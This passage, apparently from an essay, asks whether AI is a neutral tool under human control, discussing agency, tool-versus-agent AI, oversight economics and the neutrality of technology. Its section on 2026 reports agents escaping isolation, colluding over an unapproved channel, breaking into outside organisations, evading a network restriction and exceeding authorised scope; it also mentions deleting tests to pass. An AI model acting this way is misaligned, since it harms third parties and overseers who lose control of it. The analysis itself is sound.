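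For programmers, judging the work means finding faults in code, the skill in which the AI group in the Trio experiment fell furthest behind. A company that lets its junior staff skip learning this skill may later have nobody who can review the code its AI writes. If AI becomes so reliable that human reviewers do more harm than good, the skill will lose much of its value. People would then need only enough ability to cope if the system failed or its owner withdrew it.

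### Who decides whether people learn

The journalist Mike Masnick puts the responsibility on users. In Techdirt's *How To Think About AI* (2026), he writes that the problem "only comes in when people outsource their brains". This version of the controller claim, in which the user is the controller, fits the Trio experiment fairly well, since programmers with the same assistant used it in very different ways and learned very different amounts.

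It fits the Turkish experiment less well. Students with the hint version were no more conscientious than the others when they started. They learned more because someone had written different instructions for the same model. If we count the system prompt as the controller's doing, this comes close to changing the controller while keeping the system fixed. The new instructions removed about 5 of the 5.4 points lost in the exam. So the people who set up an AI system can greatly influence how it affects its users' abilities.

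The chatbot's ownership mattered much less, as with the invented writing aid. Nobody meant the plain version to do harm, and it had instructions to act as a tutor, so a charity that gave it to the same classes would probably have got the same result. To prevent the loss, an owner would have had to know about it and choose a different design.

AI may harm people who had no say in its use, such as students whose teachers prepare lessons with it. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish schools an AI tool, which most used to prepare lessons and exercises. Their students' intrinsic motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, a small drop. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, students of the weaker teachers also scored lower in their final exams. The study is still a draft and didn't test whether the teachers themselves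 had become less able.

An owner who chooses a better design may not be able to make people use it. In the maths experiment, a teacher and another staff member watched each class to make sure nobody opened a different website. A student at home can switch from the tutor that gives hints to a chatbot that gives the answer.

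## When does a tool become an agent?

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI system did nothing until somebody typed a question. An AI agent may work for hours after a single request, and the user then sees the result and perhaps a log of the steps. Anyone who says that AI is not a separate agent must explain how that is true of such a system, and the answer depends partly on what "agent" means.

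### Two meanings of "agent"

Harari told The Daily Show that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent", because it is the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, quotes the remark and calls it a mistaken but increasingly dominant way of thinking. Harari repeated the claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said that a person holding a knife decides whether to cut salad or commit murder with it, but AI is "a knife that can decide by itself" (The News, *When AI decides*, 2026). Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) reports that he based the claim on AI's ability to learn, decide and create independently.

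Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, uses a more demanding definition, in which an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct, and can reflect on itself. She holds that machines can't currently do these things. She also rejects the popular description of AI as a collaborator, because collaboration requires partners of similar status who can bear comparable moral responsibility.

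Harari and Margaryan could both be right about the same system. A program that chooses which of 40 files to rewrite is making decisions that nobody made for it, so Harari would call it an agent, but Margaryan would not if it can't reflect on its own purposes.

We can't tell from either definition whether people can control a system. Deep Blue chose its own moves against Kasparov in 1997 but endangered nobody. A guard dog probably doesn't reflect on its motives, but it needs supervision that a fence doesn't. Margaryan also writes that AI "should remain firmly under human control", which she wouldn't need to say if being a tool guaranteed it. Her point about responsibility is stronger. Nobody can fine or imprison a program, so a company that blames its "agent" for damage is avoiding the question of its own responsibility.

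### Four questions about a system

It is more useful to ask who sets the goal, how long the system acts without review, whether it can act on the world, and whether it stays within its instructions, because an observer could check the answers.

| | Spell-checker | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The manufacturer, once | The user, message by message | The programmer sets the overall goal and the agent sets the intermediate ones |
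| How long does it act without review? | One word | One reply | Minutes or hours, sometimes longer |
| Can it act on the world? | Only by marking or changing text | Only through what the reader does next | Yes, by changing files, running programs and using whatever else it has permission to use |
| Does it stay within its instructions? | Yes, though it may flag correct words | Usually, and the reader can ignore a bad reply | Usually, but a departure may have effects before anyone notices |

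The answers about goals, review and action show how much of an agent a system is, and the answer about instructions shows whether anyone controls it. The tax office's overnight system, for example, was an agent that someone controlled.

The same language model can run both a chatbot and a coding agent. The two differ in their surrounding software and their permissions, and the controller sets the permissions. A firm can therefore turn a tool into an agent in an afternoon without changing the model.

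Some of the answers are hard to determine from records. A programmer who approves every step without looking has reviewed nothing, so the time between reviews should be measured using only reviews that could have changed the outcome. Instructions can also be ambiguous. An agent told to make a program pass its tests might repair the program or delete the tests. Deleting them follows the instruction literally, but hardly any programmer would accept it.

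### Karnofsky's proposal

If agents are riskier than tools, developers could build only tools. Karnofsky (2012) made this case while reviewing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with AI vastly more intelligent than people. The charity expected such a system to pursue its goal so effectively that nobody could stop it, and wanted to find a safe goal for it. Karnofsky thought even a carefully chosen goal would probably lead to disaster, and that the charity had neglected the safer option of building a tool.

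His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described a tool as software that follows two steps:

1. Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data.
2. Show the user that action, its likely results and the alternatives.

An agent has the same first step as a tool, but its second step is to carry out the action rather than display it. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which second step to write. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user, because nothing in either step instructs it to bring about the result it has calculated. He called it "a category error" to describe such a program as wanting something. Andreessen later used the same phrase about AI in general, but Karnofsky had applied it only to programs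 that display an answer and do nothing more.

He considered the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data. He replied that the tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend that someone collect more. Others told him that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore advice about safe goals, so the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

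In the comments on his post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, two readers raised practical problems. One pointed out that the most valuable plans would be too complicated for the user to understand, so she might carry out a harmful one without knowing it. The other, a system administrator, described how he automated his own work. He first wrote something that answered a question, and once it did so reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible. He saw this progression as natural, but added that learning to do it safely had taken many errors.

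### Why people might choose agents anyway

The system administrator saved himself trouble by letting his programs act. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that most users will do the same because they want results rather than advice. For example, a driver would like to reach her destination without having to drive.

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. Suppose an insurer takes ten minutes to decide a claim: software works for five minutes, then a clerk checks the result for five. Removing the clerk would make the process twice as fast. If the software becomes ten times faster, a claim takes five and a half minutes with the clerk and half a minute without her, so removing her makes the process 11 times as fast. The better the software gets, the more the insurer gains by leaving its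 work unchecked. Mistakes also happen faster, and Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose software made ruinous trades in 2012 before staff could stop it.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves. It became better than any human only after it played against itself and discovered positions not found in the human games.

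A shorter version of this argument is that an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so it can do at least as well as a tool, and it will do better whenever acting helps. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent learns when not to act. That is a large assumption, since Karnofsky was worried about agents that act when they shouldn't.

The economic argument has held up better than the argument about intelligence. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that AI companies are trying to build agents because agents make business sense and users want them. The argument about intelligence is weaker because language models acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, as a tool would. Some tools, such as spreadsheets, remain tools, and nobody seems to want them to start work unprompted.

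Gwern doubts that even Google Maps is a pure tool. Drivers who follow its directions change the traffic, and Google learns from those changes and adjusts the service. Drivers can reject their own routes but don't review the effect on a whole city.

### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepted that people would build agents but denied that they would need a single agent with wide-ranging goals. He expected AI to develop as a collection of services, each with a limited task. A translation system, for example, might know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another, then stop. Such services would create agents, among other products. Some services could also build new services, so he thought they could eventually cover every task that a general agent could do.

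Some writers had worried that a very intelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replied that cancer research consists of many tasks, such as developing techniques, modelling cells and allocating money, and that doctors, patients and regulators already oversee parts of it. Separate systems could do these tasks, so nobody would have to hand the whole problem to one agent.

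Drexler agreed that competition would lead people to give up some decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading, which are too fast for human approval. But he thought that leaders would keep control of strategy, where they have more time and more at stake. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and leaders can choose among them quickly. He noted that the United States revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy includes very rapid responses.

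This is a good answer to the claim that competition will force people to surrender every decision. It is less reassuring about the people who choose, because a minister who picks from five options she doesn't understand keeps her authority but has little real control. Drexler himself warned that competition might favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing", and he thought preventing collections of services from behaving like agents needed more study.

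### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) made the most influential recent case that people will stay in charge of AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as a separate species. They use the phrase to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. One of these could be wrong without the others being wrong. For example, an accident with an agent might show that the description is too reassuring, but the recommendation could still be sensible.

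Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of ten thousand years ago, but are far more powerful because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to add to human power in the same way. Comparing an AI system with an unaided person is therefore misleading, because the person will have AI too.

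Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people and organisations to remain in control. Besides reading every output, a company can limit a system's permissions, monitor it, audit its work afterwards, and install automatic shut-offs that work like circuit breakers. They predict that as AI takes over more tasks, more human work will consist of specifying tasks and supervising systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business, though they also want regulation to encourage oversight. Gwern disagrees and thinks that oversight will become too expensive to keep. Who is right probably depends on who bears the losses from mistakes and how soon the mistakes are noticed. A bank that sends money to the wrong accounts will find out within days, but a software company whose agents write code that is hard to maintain may not notice for years. At the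 company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes reviewed by a human fell while output rose.

The policy part of *AI as Normal Technology* favours resilience, or preparing society to withstand failures. It warns that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would do harm if AI turns out to be normal. By contrast, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, stresses the urgency of governance and of technical work on alignment. It also suggests that the earlier essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, as its own author admits to wanting. Even if that explains the essay's popularity, it doesn't bear on whether the essay is right. A better objection is that people can supervise only what they understand and have time to check, and agents' work becomes harder to understand and check as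 their tasks get longer.

In January 2026, Kapoor defended the view in *AI As Normal Technology*, a recorded conversation from Future Knowledge. Its description presents AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that human institutions and incentives shape, and calls for a focus on governance and accountability. This restates the position without answering the objection about supervision, and the conversation took place before that summer's incidents. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a book-length version is due in 2027.

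### How much people delegate

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model itself may finish much sooner. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR gave a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

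By May 2026, METR had estimated the task-completion time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current set of tasks, so we can't use them to determine how far later models have gone beyond that.

A model with a horizon of 16 hours may still be unsafe to leave alone for 16 hours of human work. Suppose a project consists of four consecutive tasks, each as long as the horizon, and the agent has an independent 50% chance of success on each. Unsupervised, it would complete the project in one attempt out of 16 on average. If a supervisor checked each task and had the agent repeat any that failed, the project would take an average of eight attempts at single tasks. This assumes that the supervisor recognises every failure, but it shows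 why supervision can be worth paying for even when the agent is very capable. Narayanan makes a related point in his slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, where he says that tests of models don't show whether products built on them are useful.

Anthropic is one of two AI companies that have reported how much of their own research they delegate to AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is a company's estimate of itself. The rise is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, even if the ratings are generous.

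OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also from September, that it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks by OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention. That figure excludes tasks that failed despite human intervention.

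The two companies measured different things, so we can't say which delegates more. Both companies describe people supervising agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Neither figure shows how well the supervisors catch mistakes, or whether they would notice an agent doing something nobody had asked for.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to attack computer systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

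METR published a brief independent investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored, not stealing the answers.

People had set the goal by designing the test and the scoring. But nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, the agents could reach systems outside the test, and OpenAI recognised what they had done only a week after the attack ended. These agents were supposed to practise attacks, so the incident is weak evidence about how often an ordinary coding agent would exceed its instructions, but much better evidence that an agent given a limited task may act outside it.

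Drexler had expected selection to discourage activity outside a system's task, because such activity wastes resources. But in this case, learning how the scoring worked could presumably have helped the agents score well. Karnofsky's design might have prevented the intrusion, because a tool would have displayed its plan to break into another company and a person could have refused. But someone would have had to read the plans of 1,200 systems, and Gwern expects people to avoid that work.

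Other developers and models had similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, an OpenAI agent got round a restriction on internet access during training, and OpenAI stopped the run. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

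The developers remained controllers in at least the sense that they could still stop these systems. But in July, OpenAI didn't at first know that its agents were carrying out an attack, so it couldn't use that power to stop them.

### What delegation does to the extension claim

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to build a program that tracks her stock, and the program works. She now has something she couldn't have made, so AI has made her more capable. In this weakest sense, AI extends human intellect even when people delegate the work to it, as long as the result is good enough to use.

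The program is also, in a sense, the shopkeeper's doing. In *An Agent or a Tool?*, Holtgrave (2025) argues that people who use AI in the arts and elsewhere still do what they did before, but by different means. That fairly describes an artist who keeps adjusting an image until it looks right. It is harder to apply to the shopkeeper, who has never programmed and spent the weekend serving customers.

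Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, suggest a way to describe the difference using what the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called practical knowledge. Someone acting intentionally normally knows what she is doing, and why, without observing herself. A woman writing a letter doesn't need to read it to find out that she is complaining to the council. Zhang and Varshney argue that AI tools that carry out complex tasks independently make it harder for people to give reasons for actions in this way. The shopkeeper knows why she wanted a stock program, but if a customer asks why it reorders candles on Tuesdays, she has to look it up or ask the agent, as she would with a program from a hired developer.

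So the more ambitious reading, in which AI becomes part of a person's thinking, does not apply to the weekend's work. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also exclude this work by definition, since they require an extender to lack autonomy. The reading could still apply to work done before or after the weekend. If she had spent Friday with a chatbot working out what she needed to record, and had come to see her stock differently as a result, that conversation might have extended her thinking.

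The remaining reading is about whose goals AI pursues. If we count only overall goals, it fits the shopkeeper's agent and arguably the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because people designed the test those agents were taking. But only the agents chose the intermediate goal of attacking Hugging Face. A defender of this reading has to ignore such intermediate goals, even though the agents caused the damage by pursuing them.

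## Are tools neutral until someone uses them?

Harari called AI a knife that can decide by itself, which assumes that an ordinary knife plays no part in whether someone uses it to make salad or to commit murder. This assumption is the neutrality thesis, and the strongest version of the controller claim applies it to AI. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, but people who hold it often treat it as obvious. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes two examples. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly said that a hammer doesn't care whether someone builds a house with it or crushes a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry wrote that GPS was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas.

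### Pitt's defence

The fullest defence of the view that tools are neutral is a 2014 essay by the philosopher Joseph Pitt, "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Pitt defined a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates a person or group to act. For example, someone who values safety drives more slowly. A bridge has no preferences or motives, so it is hard to see how it could have values under this definition.

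Pitt also challenged his critics to point to the values. The plans for an overpass showed its height above the road, but that is only a distance, like the depth of the roadbed. In a passage Miller quotes in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, he wrote of the finished structure, "I see bricks and stones and pavement". He asked what colour the values were and how much they weighed.

Even if an object did contain values, it would be unclear whose they were. The football stadium at Virginia Tech means prestige to the university's president and a possible professional career to the players. A designer's aims also don't bind anyone who comes later. If an official builds low bridges to keep buses off a road, a manufacturer may see a chance to sell lower buses.

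Pitt accepted that engineers' values affect what they build. He thought this was trivial, because all human decisions involve values, and that it showed nothing special about technology. He wrote, "Machines don't make you do anything", and suspected that denying that tools are neutral lets people blame their tools for their own actions.

### What would refute the thesis

Pitt wrote that artefacts cannot embody values, which is a claim about every possible artefact. Heyndels points out that a single possible counterexample would therefore refute it, even one that nobody has built. A critic can agree that hammers are neutral and still reject the thesis. But a bridge that embodies values would refute the thesis without showing that a spreadsheet or a language model also embodies them.

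A weaker version of the neutrality claim holds that artefacts embody values, but that these always conflict and cancel out. Heyndels doubts that anyone could add up these values, or that the total would always be zero. An article from OEB compares this kind of neutrality to a ball that lies still only because opposing forces balance, and starts rolling as soon as one of them grows. A technology that was neutral in this way could stop being neutral when its circumstances changed.

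Heyndels's own objection is that Pitt treated artefacts as mere physical objects, and so looked for values among properties like weight and colour. Artefacts also have functions, which is why a car can malfunction and a boulder can't, although both have a mass and a shape. Historians can find out what people made a thing for, and we can then judge that purpose. The spikes on some city benches, for example, are there to stop homeless people from sleeping on them.

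Pitt could reply that the historian finds the purpose in an archive, not in the bench, and that two identical benches might have different histories. That is a fair point about where the purpose is, but a bench's history doesn't change how it affects someone looking for a place to sleep.

### Bridges, moulding machines and tomatoes

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986, first published 1980), Winner described two ways artefacts can be political. A design can settle a dispute within a community, or a technology can require a particular kind of authority.

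Winner's best-known example of a design that settles a dispute is a set of low overpasses built by Robert Moses, who built roads and parks in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. Some of the overpasses above his Long Island parkways were only nine feet above the kerb, too low for twelve-foot buses. Winner, relying on Moses's biographer Robert Caro, wrote that Moses wanted to keep out poor and black people, who mostly used public transport. One result was to limit their access to the public park at Jones Beach.

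Other scholars dispute this history. Bernward Joerges concluded in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that the story is "counterfactual". Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, placed it among the "urban legends" of research on science and technology. Heyndels replies that an invented example can refute Pitt, because Pitt's thesis covers possible artefacts as well as real ones. He is right about the logic, but an invented bridge is not evidence that design has ever kept anyone away from a beach. Anyone arguing that designs have shaped society needs real cases.

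Another of Winner's examples is from the mid-1880s, when Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines in his Chicago harvester factory at an estimated cost of $500,000. Unskilled workers could run them, but the machines produced worse castings at a higher cost than before. The company abandoned them after three years, by which time they had served their purpose of getting rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union.

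A defender of neutrality can easily explain this case, since McCormick wanted to break the union and used the machines to do it. The same explanation works for Moses, if the story about him is true. Both cases even support the claim that a tool's controllers determine its effects, since an owner or official with other aims would have built something else.

The mechanical tomato harvester is harder to explain in this way. University of California researchers developed it, and it cut harvesting costs by about $5 to $7 a ton. But each machine cost more than $50,000, which made it practical only for large growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. As far as Winner knew, nobody claimed that this was a plot. People chose to develop and buy the harvester,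 but none of them had to want small farms to close.

Winner's main example of a technology that requires a kind of authority is the atom bomb. Any state that has one, whether it is a democracy or a dictatorship, needs a strict chain of command to guard it. Friedrich Engels had argued in 1872 that cotton mills were similar, because the workers' hours would have to follow the steam engine even if the workers owned the mill. Winner distinguished technologies that require a kind of authority from those that are only compatible with it. Solar power may suit communities that want to run their own affairs, but dictatorships can use it too.

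If Winner is right about the bomb, a technology can influence what kind of controllers it has. The claim that controllers determine AI's effects usually treats them as the cause and the technology as a tool they pick up. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) mentions Harari's argument that AI favours centralised government because it needs large amounts of data and computing power. That argument would show at most that AI is compatible with centralised government, not that AI requires it, and the paper notes that others disagree with Harari.

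### Designs that outlast their designers

Pitt's point that all decisions involve values leaves out how long some decisions last. Miller argues that material things preserve their makers' priorities after everyone else's have changed. New York's subway, for example, has many staircases, few lifts and narrow platforms. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people by drawing different plans. The people who run it today may want every passenger to be able to use it, but they would have to dig up much of it and move water pipes and cables.

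In this case, the harm has continued under new controllers. Defenders of the view that tools are neutral can point out that the present managers could rebuild the stations, but the old design contributes to the harm partly by making it expensive to fix.

Miller also proposes a way to find values by investigation. An artefact embodies a value if it has a function that serves the value, if the function needs certain physical features to work well, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. For example, bars that divide a city bench into seats stop people from lying down, but a council could say that they help older people to stand up. If that is a reasonable justification, the principle no longer settles the matter. The principle is even harder to apply to a language model, because the model uses the same skill to write a persuasive vaccination leaflet as to write a fraudulent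 message. Miller offers the principle only as a sufficient condition, so an artefact that fails it may still embody a value.

### When an act becomes cheap

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, restates the neutrality thesis as a claim about effects. In his version, an invention can do more harm than good only if people have vicious preferences or its users act out of ignorance. A vicious preference is one we should condemn someone merely for having. He grants that even the Nazi gas chambers might be neutral in this sense, because nobody would have built them without vicious preferences.

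His objection is that inventions change what people do by changing how much money, time or effort each option takes. Suppose a woman who lives three hours from New York goes to her local theatre. A fast train then cuts the journey to an hour, and she starts going to Broadway, though her taste in theatre hasn't changed.

A tool can also change how much practice a task takes. Upper-class Japanese men learned to fight with swords from childhood, but an untrained person with a gun could kill one of them. The essay *On Guns and other Devices* suggests that this is why Japan's rulers took control of guns in the seventeenth century. The rulers seem to have thought that the choice of weapon mattered, even though, as the slogan says, people do the killing with either one.

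To see how much an invention can explain, suppose each of 100 people could gain 5 points by doing something, such as fishing a lake with a very large net. Each act also does 6 points of harm, shared equally among all 100, so each person bears 0.06 points. At first, a person must give up 10 points to act. Then an invention reduces that to 2.

| | Act costs 10 | Act costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the act is worth to the person | 5 | 5 |
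| Her gain from acting, before any harm | −5 | 3 |
| People who act | 0 | 100 |
| Total harm | 0 | 600 |
| Each person's final result | 0 | −3 |

After the invention, each person gains 3 points and suffers 6 points of harm, so everyone is worse off. But anyone who stops alone loses even more, because they give up 3 points and avoid only 0.06 points of harm.

People want the same things in both columns, so their wants can't explain the difference between them. In that sense the invention accounts for all 600 points of harm. But if everyone had fully counted the harm to others, nobody would have acted in either column, so a defender of neutrality can attribute the same 600 points to the users' disregard for one another. Both are right because the harm needs both causes, as we saw when we changed the system and the controller one at a time.

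The defender has a stronger case if some people want the act more than others do. Suppose it is worth 12 points to ten of the 100. Those ten act even when it costs 10, so their wishes alone explain the 60 points of harm that occur before the invention. The other 540 points appear only when the cost is low and people ignore what others lose.

The disagreement is then about whether ignoring it is a vice. Morrow thinks it usually isn't, because morality can't require people to keep sacrificing their own interests, especially when one person's sacrifice achieves almost nothing. But according to a commentary published by IEET, a fisherman who knows he is contributing to overfishing deserves some blame.

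The answer probably depends on what stopping would achieve. In the example, one person who stopped would lose 3 points and save the other 99 people a total of nearly 6, which is a good reason to stop. But if other boats would catch the fish she left, stopping would save almost nothing, and it would be much harder to blame her for continuing.

Morrow has a further reply that doesn't depend on blame. Limited selfishness and impatience are so common that any technology will have to work among people who have them. Blaming the harm on these failings would be like blaming an insecticide's harm to people on how easily the human body is poisoned.

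Making an act easier can also do good. The IEET commentary gives the example of monitoring technology, which makes agreements easier to enforce. If a fishing community could easily check every boat's catch, it might be able to enforce the quota that all its members want.

### What a model does before anyone gives it a task

A hammer is heavy and hard whoever holds it, but it doesn't choose between actions. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that AI systems differ because they respond to their surroundings and make decisions. We can therefore ask how an AI system would behave across many situations, as we might ask whether a person is kind, though the question makes little sense for a hammer.

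Suppose a researcher gives a language model no system prompt and asks it 100 times for a story about an engineer, without specifying the engineer's sex. If the engineer is a man in 90 of the stories, the model has a tendency that no user asked for. Pitt asked where anyone should look for a value, and a count like this is one place to look. Anyone can repeat it, though it doesn't show that the model endorses anything.

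Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, argue against Pitt using his own account of values, which connects them with decisions. A bridge makes no decisions, but an AI agent ranks the available actions and chooses one. In their view, an agent embodies a moral value if it contains a model that ranks options by that value and its choices reliably follow the ranking. A cash machine doesn't meet this condition, because it reports balances honestly only by following instructions and contains no representation of honesty.

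Their evidence comes from tests that other researchers published in 2023, using 134 text adventure games. The researchers had labelled the choices in each game for lying, stealing, killing and other harms. One agent learned by trial and error to collect as many of a game's achievements as possible. Another version had an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's moral judgements. This model scored each option for immorality, and the agent then expected less reward from options with higher scores. The version with the conscience behaved better in ten of the 13 categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing.

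Swoboda and Lauwaert also report that an agent built on GPT-4 behaved better in every category except deception when it was instructed to be moral. This is weaker evidence for their conclusion than the artificial conscience, because the conscience is part of the system. If we count instructions as the controller's doing, the GPT-4 result shows that a controller can influence a model, which defenders of neutrality already believe.

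The version without a conscience is described as value-free, but it also ranked its options. It had learned to shoot someone when doing so would earn an achievement. The agent wasn't neutral without the conscience, because its ranking gave other characters' lives no weight unless they affected the score.

Pitt could still say that neither agent endorses anything, because both only calculate. Swoboda and Lauwaert don't claim that such agents are conscious or equal to humans. But the claim that controllers determine what AI does is about effects, and an agent's tendency to shoot affects what happens whether or not we call that tendency a value.

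### Are the tendencies just its makers' choices?

Fei-Fei Li's remark that the values of tools are human values suggests another reply. Any tendencies a model has came from its makers, so the values are still theirs. This is clearly true of the artificial conscience, which researchers added on purpose, and of any tendency a developer builds in to steer users.

The claim that a tool reflects its makers' values is less convincing when the makers didn't want the behaviour. Miller describes a 2009 video in which an HP camera followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. He thinks such failures may reveal the makers' unspoken assumptions about whose needs mattered. That is possible, but bias can also come from the data. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe language systems that learned from their training text to associate certain jobs with men or women. An unprejudiced developer would probably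 have got the same result by training the same system on the same text.

The incidents of 2026 are a stronger test. OpenAI hadn't chosen Hugging Face as a target, and it would hardly have cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra if the model had behaved as intended. OpenAI's decisions about how to train these systems and whether to release them matter a great deal, but the company didn't choose how the systems behaved.

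A defender could argue instead that makers are responsible for a tool's effects even when they didn't choose them. Heyndels argues that makers can be to blame for harm they didn't intend, because they may be to blame for their ignorance. But when a landlord never has the boiler checked and it leaks, the landlord is to blame and the faulty boiler is still part of the explanation. Similarly, we can hold a developer fully responsible for what a model does without assuming that the developer's aims determined it.

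A developer who discovers a tendency in a model and releases the model anyway has chosen to accept that tendency. Other firms may then build products on the model and inherit the tendency without knowing it is there.

### What remains of neutrality

Users' aims still explain a great deal. The clinic and the fraud ring described at the beginning can use the same model, and their results differ mostly because they ask it to do different things. Users' aims matter especially with general-purpose systems, since a language model has many more possible uses than a bench with spikes.

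Like Margaryan, Pitt was right to warn against blaming technology for what people decide. But the neutrality thesis can also be an excuse. Miller points out that weapons companies avoid responsibility by saying they only supply neutral tools. He also quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who admitted exploiting technicians' "often blind devotion" to their tasks. Speer thought they had no scruples because technology seemed morally neutral to them.

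None of this establishes the strongest controller claim, which requires the technology to contribute nothing to the effects. Pitt's thesis wouldn't establish it even if it were true, because something without values can still affect what happens. An icy road has no values, but it can make careful drivers crash. Morrow's version would help the claim more because it is about effects. But the example of the easy act refutes it unless taking a small gain that harms other people is always a vice, and in that case nearly every user has that vice.

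## Who controls an AI system that millions of people use?

Users' aims explain much of what a general-purpose tool does, but the user of an AI system is rarely its only controller. A deploying firm usually builds the product, a developer trains the model inside it, and a state makes laws that bind all three. One organisation can have more than one of these roles. OpenAI, for example, both trains its models and runs ChatGPT, and an army that uses AI is both a user and part of a state.

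### One question, four controllers

Suppose a tenant whose heating has failed asks the chatbot on her housing association's website whether she may withhold rent until it is fixed. The association's software adds a system prompt to her question, telling the model to send anyone with a fault to the repairs form and never to discuss withholding rent. She receives a polite message with a link to the form. The model's training determines how closely it follows the association's instructions, and whether it would lie to her if the instructions required it.

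The law determines whether a tenant may withhold rent, and it may also make her housing association liable if its chatbot misleads her. But if the chatbot's reply doesn't mention withholding rent, she can't tell whether the law, the association or the AI developer is the reason. Another chatbot might give her a better answer, but it couldn't tell her why the first one left this out.

| Controller | What it can change | What it usually can't see | Who can overrule it |
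|---|---|---|---|
| User | Her request, and what she does with the answer | The system prompt, the training, and what other users get | The deploying firm, which can refuse requests or close her account |
| Deploying firm | The system prompt, the permissions, and which model it buys | How the developer trained the model, and when the model will ignore instructions | The developer, through its terms or by withdrawing the model, and the state |
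| Developer | The training, the terms of use, and updates | Much of what customers do with the model, and often why it gives a particular answer | The state, and sometimes large customers |
| State | Laws, and the contracts it signs as a customer | What companies don't report | Courts, and in some countries voters |

In practice, these powers are less clearly divided. Users sometimes get round a system prompt by wording a request cleverly. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download and can't withdraw those copies later. A firm that runs its own copy can retrain it, which gives the firm most of the developer's powers.

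States often have less control over AI systems than their laws suggest. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) describes what happened when China prohibited companies from engineering emotional dependence on humanlike AI. Major platforms chose to comply by removing their companion features altogether, and millions of users lost the interactions they had built up.

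### Does changing the controller change the effect?

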